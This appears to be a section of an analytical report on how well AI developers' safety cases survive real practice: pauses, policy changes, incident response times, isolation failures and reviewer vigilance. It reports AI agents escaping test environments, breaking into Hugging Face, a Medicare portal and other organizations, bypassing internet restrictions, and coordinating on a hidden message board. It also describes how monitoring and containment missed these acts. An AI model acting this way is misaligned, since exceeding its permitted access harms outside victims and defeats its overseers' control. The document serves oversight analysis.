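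| Astra's test results, early August | Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | In stages; many workloads were still on hold on August 18 |
| Both of the above | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Both of the above | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | August 28 |
| An agent got round its internet restrictions, September 20 | All training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | October 1 |

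The hold on Astra matches the five steps most closely. Tests over a few days produced worrying results, experts assessed them, and OpenAI reached its conclusion on the night of August 6. It announced the hold the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not only before release, for any model that reaches the Critical level. This rule applied to Astra, and OpenAI acted on it within a day.

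In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold, judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and released it two days later. OpenAI had been strengthening the safeguards since early August, so the short gap before release is less of a weakness than the fact that OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the safeguards and stood to gain from the release.

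The two-week pause in training is harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of development over safety, and reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical level. The framework's text calls for adequate safeguards during development, which may or may not require a pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after that incident to harden its infrastructure. If managers paused because they thought it wise, the pause shows that they will accept setbacks for safety. It is much better evidence of this than a drill, because OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from meeting its new security standards. It is weaker evidence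 that managers would follow a written rule they thought unwise.

In September, the warning reached a person, but the decision to stop came late. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule, which OpenAI had published about a month earlier, applied to that alert, staff took five times as long as it allowed.

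After stopping the run, OpenAI paused similar work on its most capable models and abandoned training of the model involved. Its report mentions a safety case, which "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false, but the second seems to have held, since an alert reached a reviewer. Neither assumption covers what staff would do after an alert, which is when the two and a half hours passed.

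Someone also has to decide when to restart. In Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026), Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organization Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or just patch the problem and resume as fast as possible. OpenAI resumed after 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes its statement that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity". OpenAI therefore looked beyond the original gap, but its statement doesn't rule out routes that take more effort to exploit.

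These episodes show that a warning at an AI company can lead to a costly decision to stop, but not how often it does. The public knows about them because OpenAI announced them, and a company wouldn't announce a warning that a manager had dismissed.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective February 24, 2026, replaced this with narrower commitments.

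Under the current text, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it did not commit to doing so.

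Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. According to the policy, this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

The argument may well be right about the total risk to the world, but a safety case covers only one system, and a competitor's recklessness doesn't make that system safe. A case written in 2025 that relied on Anthropic's promise to pause would have lost that support in February 2026, however good Anthropic's reasons were.

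Some people had relied on the promise. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change, one reader recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticizes the company but thinks it better to drop a commitment openly than to break it silently later. A weaker promise is easier to keep, but keeping it supports less of the argument in a safety case.

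OpenAI can also change its rules. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported that the 2025 revision lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after the framework led to the hold on Astra, OpenAI announced it would revise the framework again. The revision could make the framework stricter, since the company wants it to cover more of the training process.

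### Following a procedure and keeping it

Even if staff follow a procedure perfectly, the company can weaken or drop it. A safety case meant to hold for a year therefore depends on the company keeping the procedure intact as well as following it.

Anthropic's own review of its first year under the policy shows how the two come apart. In October 2024 the company disclosed four shortfalls:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
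- It changed a test of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- It left some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities out of some tests.
- It did not design the tests in one domain to establish a safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them, since outsiders would probably never have noticed. It responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps. In the other three cases it changed the policy, including by extending the deadline to six months. It had a sensible reason for the extension, since the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. But tests that would once have been two months late are now on time, so the yearly compliance review that Anthropic has since promised to commission would find nothing wrong with them,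 even though a safety case that assumed tests every three months would be false.

Such changes are common. Anthropic had replaced eight versions of the policy by July 2026, and only the first had lasted a full year. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight. In April, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But in July, to protect sensitive information, Anthropic stopped requiring that all regular-clearance staff receive unredacted Risk Reports and set a minimum of 200 employees instead.

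Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. The company also promises either to keep its safeguards in line with their description in a Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. A reader could therefore rely on a safeguard for up to six months after Anthropic had changed it.

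A procedure protects people throughout the year only if the company keeps it and staff follow it. If, to use invented figures, the company has a 75% chance of keeping the procedure and staff have a 98% chance of following it while it is in force, the chance of both is about 74%. Better training can add at most two percentage points, because the main risk is that the company will drop the procedure.

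A developer could deal with this by naming the rules its safety case depends on and stating that the case lapses if any of them changes. OpenAI could write, for instance, that its case is void if it relaxes the 30-minute rule. The company could still relax the rule, but it would then have to write a new case.

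## Incident response within the time the argument allows

A developer can follow its procedure without changing it and still respond too late. If a safety case relies on a promise to correct faults, staff have to finish the correction before risk passes the threshold in the case. In that time they have to detect the problem, triage it (work out what it is and how serious it is), decide what to do, build a repair and roll it out everywhere the model runs, and a delay at one stage leaves less time for the others.

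### How much time a developer has

Suppose that a new jailbreak starts to spread and the risk from a deployed model begins to rise. The risk starts at *r*, doubles every *d* days, and must stay below a threshold *T*. It reaches the threshold after log₂(*T*/*r*) doublings, so:

time left = *d* × log₂(*T*/*r*)

In an example with invented values, risk starts at a quarter of the threshold and doubles every 21 days, so it reaches the threshold after two doublings, or 42 days. The one-month promise in claim C2.1 allows 30 days for the correction, which leaves 12 to spare. But the company in that sketch counts its month from the day it finds the problem, and risk may already have been rising. If staff take two weeks to notice the problem and 30 days to correct it, they finish on day 44, two days too late. If risk starts at 0.4 of the threshold, the developer has only about 28 days, so a 30-day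 response is too slow even if staff notice at once.

| Starting risk | Doubling time | Time left | Days to spare if staff notice at once | Days to spare if noticing takes two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T*/8 | 21 days | 63 days | 33 | 19 |
| *T*/4 | 21 days | 42 days | 12 | −2 |
| 0.4*T* | 21 days | 28 days | −2 | −16 |
| *T*/4 | 10 days | 20 days | −10 | −24 |

A slightly late response does little harm in this model. With a doubling time of 21 days, risk is about 7% above the threshold two days after crossing it, and 2.7 times the threshold after thirty days. Steady doubling is a simplification, since risk eventually levels off in Clymer and colleagues' own simulation.

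A developer can gain time by restricting access first and repairing the fault afterwards. If it contains the problem within a day, risk stops rising and the repair can take as long as it needs. The most useful intervals to measure in real incidents are therefore how long the developer takes to notice a problem after it starts, and how long it then takes to contain it.

### The Hugging Face incident

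In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment without direct internet access. AI agents running on these models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. METR published its own findings the same day, based on six days that three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's report.

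| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads on-call staff to a hacking test; they advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and take it offline |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
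| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A new alert reaches OpenAI, and staff begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test from running |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
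| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down a further version from the same model family |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

OpenAI acted fairly quickly after the July 19 alert. But the alert came 11 days after the agents regained internet access and six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended, so even an instant response would not have protected Hugging Face.

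Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that it had found the intruder earlier that week, removed it, rebuilt the affected machines and informed law enforcement. It did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI learned of its own part three days later, after its responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company about them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already replaced some of these credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

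#### The earlier warnings

OpenAI had three chances to act before the break-in. In late May, a team saw some of the behaviour that later led to it. On June 27, on-call staff received an alert, traced it to the right source and still let the test continue. But on July 5, responders took the compromised service offline. They also removed the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses before tests resumed.

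Staff found and corrected a fault within about two days of the July 5 incident, which would satisfy a response deadline, but they corrected only the fault they knew about. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the incident were unaware of the message board and did not appreciate why communication between agents mattered. Another team had seen the message board in May. A safety case that relies on repair time therefore also needs evidence that staff repaired the right problem.

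Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's report concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, although it is easier to catch an incident after studying it. An earlier page would have helped only if staff acted on it, and on June 27 they had two weeks' warning and let the test run.

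#### What outsiders can confirm

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports OpenAI's account of when the agents acted. The investigators read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, relying heavily on AI tools to analyse them. They dated the first post on the main message board to the evening of July 8 and the start of the attack to July 11. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

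The investigators did not check how OpenAI responded, because the company's own investigation and repairs were outside their scope. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Hugging Face's post independently confirms when the outside disclosure happened. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation who say that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over. But OpenAI's account is the only public source for the time between the July 19 alert and containment. OpenAI probably did not choose the dates to look good, because they are unflattering.

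### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to find another intrusion by one of its agents. On June 18, an agent doing research on public medical spending for an internal evaluation gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The portal belongs to Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

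OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing its agents' earlier activity because of the Hugging Face incident. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the date as August 11. OpenAI notified Services Australia on September 10. By those dates, discovery took 54 days and notice another 30, making up the 84 days that Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained about.

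The second interval alone is as long as the whole correction period promised in C2.1. Telling a victim is different from correcting a fault, and OpenAI had been tightening its research environment since July, so it may have closed the gap before it knew about this case. But only Services Australia could repair the portal and check its systems for other damage, and it could not start until somebody told it about the problem.

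The agency then lost more time. OpenAI had written to a public inbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws. Staff checked it once a day, and a minister admitted that the government could have handled the inbox better, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, staff read the email on September 11, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on September 15, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. By then, 96 days had passed since the intrusion.

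#### OpenAI's reply

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 and told it that the company's response "was not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also accepted that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email.

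Waiting for the facts is a poor policy when the other organization doesn't know that it has been attacked, though it is understandable because an early warning may turn out to be wrong. A brief notice in August would have let Services Australia preserve its records and start looking while OpenAI finished its investigation.

OpenAI now promises to notify affected organizations immediately, even with partial information, and to send them regular updates. It is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon claimed that real-time monitoring of training had already allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. If true, that is much faster than 84 days, but it is one case from a week when the company was under intense pressure from Australian politicians.

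### What a few incidents can show

These cases refute the claim that a leading developer will always notice a serious problem within a month. They are much less useful for estimating how long developers usually take. An incident that staff contain within ten minutes rarely makes the news, so public cases probably overstate the usual delay. But nobody can count the incidents that developers have not found yet, and those have the longest delays. For example, a July survey of OpenAI's response times would have left out the Medicare intrusion, which was already more than a month old.

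OpenAI (2026) reported on July 28 that it had found "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. By early October, it had told more than 100 organizations about security incidents involving its agents. The two figures may cover different kinds of incident, but a review can apparently find many more incidents after the first announcement. A company that searched less thoroughly would find fewer incidents, and its response times would look better. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases involving Australian government websites.

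Both incidents also took place in internal research environments, whereas C2.1 is about a product on sale. OpenAI found that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged many of the agents' actions, so it might notice a similar problem in a product sooner. Containing the problem might take longer, because withdrawing a product costs money and disrupts customers, not just some researchers.

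OpenAI could settle some of this by publishing four dates for each incident: when the problem began, when staff noticed it, when they contained it and when they told the people affected. If there were 100 independent incidents and staff had contained every one within the time its safety argument allowed, a reviewer could be 95% confident that the true rate of late responses was below about 3%. The evidence would be weaker if many of the incidents came from a few training runs with the same flaw.

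### Written commitments on response time

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union, sets no deadline for containing or remedying a safety incident. It refers to a separate incident response plan, under which staff decide whether an event is a safety incident, judge its severity and inform the right teams. Those teams investigate and, "if necessary", contain the problem. OpenAI promises longer-term repairs after the investigation, and a retrospective "if needed". It will report incidents to authorities within legal deadlines.

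OpenAI does set deadlines for paperwork in the same document. It will publish material updates to the framework within 30 days of making them, and will decide at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need revision. The internal response plan may also contain time limits for incidents, but an outside reader of a safety case could not rely on them.

A reasonable argument for leaving the time open is that incidents vary, and a fixed deadline for repairs might encourage staff to declare a fault fixed before they understand it. Staff did roughly that on July 5, even without a deadline. A deadline for containment would carry less of that risk, because staff can stop a test or restrict access before they know the cause.

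After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted targets of this kind, including the 30-minute rule for pausing work after the most severe alerts. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. It was building tools to stop whole classes of tests at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. A new protocol is to set out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may order a pause. That could help avoid the problem of July 5, when one team had information that another needed.

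On July 19, the 30-minute rule would have saved at most about five hours, after the attack on Hugging Face was over. On June 27, it could have prevented the attack if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. That alert was genuine, so staff could not have shown it to be false, and the rule would have called for a pause two weeks before the break-in. In the Medicare case, nobody received an alert in June, so the 30 minutes would never have started.

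To meet the 42-day limit in the invented example, a developer would have to notice the problem within 12 days and correct it within 30. In the Medicare case, the problem went unnoticed for 54 days. OpenAI has published targets only for the first hour after an alert.

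## Access control and keeping safeguards as described

A safety case describes a specific system, and staff have to make sure that the system they run matches the description. The author usually assumes that only authorized people can access the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a version without safeguards, that test environments are as isolated as the case states, and that the model and safeguards in use are the ones the developer evaluated.

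### Configuration management

Configuration management means recording exactly what a system consists of and approving every change to it. For an AI model, the record would list the model version, the filters and monitors around it, the instructions it receives, the networks it can reach, and the people and programs with access. When an engineer proposes a change, somebody works out which test results depend on the altered item and repeats those tests. DeepMind's outside reviewers treated weak configuration management as enough on its own to undermine a safety case based on test results.

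Test results for one version of a model can be badly wrong for another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes a simulated hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Mythos 5.1. A developer that tested Mythos 5.1 but ran Mythos 5 would underestimate the rate by more than half. Anthropic is unsure how far these simulated rates apply to real use, but that uncertainty is no reason to expect the two versions to behave alike.

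Safeguards matter as much as access control. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that happened during tests of models running without safeguard filters. It found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three.

### The misconfigured evaluations

Developers remove a model's safeguards when they test its hacking skills, to measure what it can do without them. As Anthropic acknowledged, this is safe only if the test environment confines the model. Each test therefore needs its own small safety argument, based mainly on the environment being isolated.

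In 2026, four companies disclosed that this premise had been false. All four were working with Irregular, a security company that builds and runs such tests. In each case, the model was supposed to break into a fictional target, but it could reach the internet and broke into a real organization's systems.

| Developer | When the break-ins happened | When the developer learned of them | Public disclosure |
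|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Earliest in April | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September 9 |
| OpenAI | Not given | Not given | August 4 |
| Meta | Not given | Late July, from Irregular | August 5 |
| Google, three incidents | May | Late July | September 18 |

The incidents with known dates went unnoticed for roughly two to seven months. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review and stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organizations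 Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

That first review covered 141,006 test runs but was incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found more runs with internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A full record of which test environments could reach the internet would probably have let staff identify all the relevant runs in July.

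In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office argued that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is plausible for the checks Anthropic had at the time, which were mostly automated reviews of a sample of transcripts after the fact. The first three incidents involved only six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample would have needed to include about 39% of all runs, or some 55,000 transcripts, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the six. Testing the connection before the first run would probably have revealed the fault immediately.

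Google told Reuters that it had made sure the three affected organizations knew about the incidents and had worked with Irregular on changes to testing (*Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). It did not tell the public for about seven weeks. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google felt the incidents did not require public disclosure.

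### Who was responsible for isolation

Irregular built the environments and chose the names of the fictional targets, one of which matched a real website. Anthropic wrote the instructions, telling the model that it had no internet access but not limiting where it could look for its target. Neither company knew about the open internet connection. Anthropic concedes that both could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

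The companies describe the mistake differently. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular", according to *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz). Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between the two sides. An unnamed source quoted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) said that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, in tests that typically have internet access. If so, each side may have had a different idea of the correct setting. A configuration record that both had to approve would have revealed the difference.

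In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor Irregular says its tests usually involve thousands of runs with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, and that it considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic scenarios. It attributes the matching name to "human oversight" and plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup and assumptions with customers. Semafor reported that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests.

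This account leaves it unclear how far the fault extended. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each involved a different one. If Anthropic is right, disabling one scenario would not have been enough, though cutting off the internet would be. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward complained that the post had no dates, no named owners for the repairs, and no criteria outsiders could use to verify them. A developer would need all three to rely on Irregular's repairs in a safety case.

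A developer that hires a contractor to do part of the isolation work still has to show that the work was done. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

### Reasoning text in training

Anthropic's 2024 sketches included a promise not to train a model against measurements that the safety case would need. The company has tried to follow a similar rule for reasoning text, the steps a model writes out while working toward an answer. Developers read this text for signs that a model intends harm, and training on it could teach the model to hide those signs.

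In its 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule. A technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, each of which is one attempt at a training task. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down.

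Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier lapses. One was a separate error in the training of Opus 4.6, which exposed less than 0.01% of samples. The other was an exposure during the training of Claude Opus 4, which apparently happened because staff were unsure whether they were supposed to avoid it.

Redwood argues that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error, provided the person checking knew what to look for. The arithmetic supports this, since if 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one of them. For the smaller error, the chance that such a sample includes an affected episode is at most about 1%, so a developer needs another way to find rare faults. Redwood suggests, among other things, automatically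 altering the reasoning text and checking whether the reward changes. It estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours and that setting up a fairly reliable process to prevent it would have taken a couple of person-weeks, though it says it is speculating about how Anthropic works.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) traces the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments (the tasks and scoring rules a model trains on). By spring, staff were producing environments faster than the company's systems could vet them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the software. It introduced a common specification and technical measures against further leaks, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. During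 the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and misconfigurations.

A safety case for Mythos Preview that relied on clean reasoning text would have had an undercutting defeater that its authors might not have known about. The damage to Anthropic's own argument was probably small. Redwood notes that Anthropic relied little on reasoning text in its risk report, and thinks the company takes more care over the parts of its safety plan that matter most. Still, the sketch's statement that the developer never trained on a measurement would have been false here, even though Anthropic was trying to avoid such training.

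### Contractors and other people with access

Authorized users may still be using a version without the safeguards that the safety case describes. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. During those eleven months, a safety case could have reported accurate test results for the filters and still been wrong to claim that they covered everyone outside the company. The figure of 133 million chats measures unfiltered use, not resulting harm.

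Programs need access controls too. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the process failures that Anthropic disclosed in August, including one in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

Outside evaluators also hold keys to models, so a developer's security depends partly on theirs. METR (2026) disclosed on August 31 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses. The stolen key worked only for public models, and the theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would be far more serious.

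### Anthropic's corrective measures

In the August 31 post, Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The table lists its main corrective measures and the work people must still do for each to succeed.

| Area | Anthropic's measure | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Its own hacking tests | A classifier blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a human | Investigate the alert |
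| Outside evaluators' environments | No internet access by default, and a check of the isolation before every evaluation | Carry out the check each time |
| Instructions to the model | Every prompt states the targets, permitted actions and network limits | Write them correctly for each test |
| Monitoring by evaluators | A monitor that knows the limits of the exercise ends any run that crosses them | Tell the monitor the right limits |
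| Higher-risk training environments | A pause of several weeks and a similar classifier; some remain paused | Review the remaining environments |
| Access to model weights | Fewer people and programs with standing access | Refuse requests that would reverse this |
| Computing clusters | Outbound traffic blocked by default | Approve exceptions carefully |

Anthropic moved its high-risk hacking tests into stronger isolation and used its models to look for weaknesses in that isolation. It expanded its monitoring of AI agents inside the company and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Outside evaluators must keep access keys out of the test environment and confirm that each task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its intended target often looks for another.

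Anthropic began some of the security work in April, before it knew about the break-ins. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their usual work, and most had done so by early summer. But Anthropic concedes that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside companies.

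Measures that work by default are the most useful for a safety case. If a cluster blocks outbound traffic unless somebody approves it, a forgotten check is much less likely to give a model internet access. Because a lapse is then less likely to cause harm, the case can depend less on staff reliability. The rules for outside evaluators depend more on people following them. Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these rules, and has resumed outside hacking tests with the rules in place, but it still relies on those organizations to comply.

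Isolation also can't be used for tests that need internet access. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions. For such tests, Anthropic says it will work with evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and permission to speak to employees about confidential matters.

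### Competence and willingness

Most of these failures were due to a lack of competence. Anthropic gained nothing from an open internet connection in a test environment, and it was trying to keep reasoning text out of the reward calculation. When staff found worrying transcripts in July, they stopped the tests the same day. A reviewer who asked only whether the company intended to follow its procedures could have received an honest yes without learning about the open connection.

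The models' behaviour also contributed. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also believed that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so each still depended on the organizational failure.

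A company's willingness to follow its procedures affects how competently it does so, because it influences how much time and money staff get. Anthropic let training environments be produced faster than it could check them, and developers accepted tests with turnarounds of two or three days. If Redwood's estimate is roughly right, a couple of person-weeks of work could have prevented most of the exposure of reasoning text. Anthropic accepted a much larger burden in April, when it froze changes for a month. Its earlier failure to do the smaller amount of work therefore looks more like a misjudgement of the risk than a refusal to make the effort, but a second exposure of the same kind makes that explanation less convincing.

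## Staff vigilance under workload and commercial pressure

Several of Anthropic's corrective measures require staff to repeat a check carefully, such as confirming before every outside evaluation that the test environment is isolated. Staff will probably do this well in the weeks after an incident. But a safety case must hold for months or years, and for most of that time they will find nothing wrong when they check.

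### The reviewing that safety cases depend on

In the sketch by Clymer and colleagues, a person reviews the most egregious requests that the safeguards catch and reports the user to the authorities. The red team may spend months looking for new jailbreaks. In Anthropic's 2024 sketches, staff read transcripts of tasks the model failed to check that it was really trying. They also study sessions that set off an alarm for harmful intent. The developer intends that alarm never to go off during public use, so staff would get very little practice at studying those sessions.

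Anthropic has also relied on human attention for a real model. In its pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) expected employees' ordinary use of the model to be one of the main ways the company would discover a sabotage attempt. People also reviewed changes to shared code before merging them and audited a small part of the model's coding work inside the company. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 still listed informal monitoring by staff among its safeguards.

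The pilot report is more open about this reliance than the sketches are, because Anthropic lists conditions in it that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One is that fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of the model's behaviour in a risky setting. Another is that the model does nearly all the work in some critical safety function and no human expert routinely reviews that work in enough depth. The depth of a review is much harder to observe than the number of staff, and it can decline while reviewers still sign off on every item.

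### Long watches and rare targets

In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

This decline probably applies to an engineer watching live activity on a screen overnight, but it applies less well to someone reading transcripts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signal in experiments like Mackworth's appears briefly and vanishes, whereas a medical scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A transcript also stays on the screen, and its reader can take a break.

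People miss targets more often when they are rare, even if the material stays in view. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did. In other laboratory studies, untrained people have missed 40% or more of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Training doesn't remove the effect, which researchers have also found in radiologists and airport screeners (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

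There are at least two plausible reasons why people miss rare targets. People who rarely find anything may become quicker to conclude that nothing is there, and they may also stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed the misses of rare targets mainly to wandering attention.

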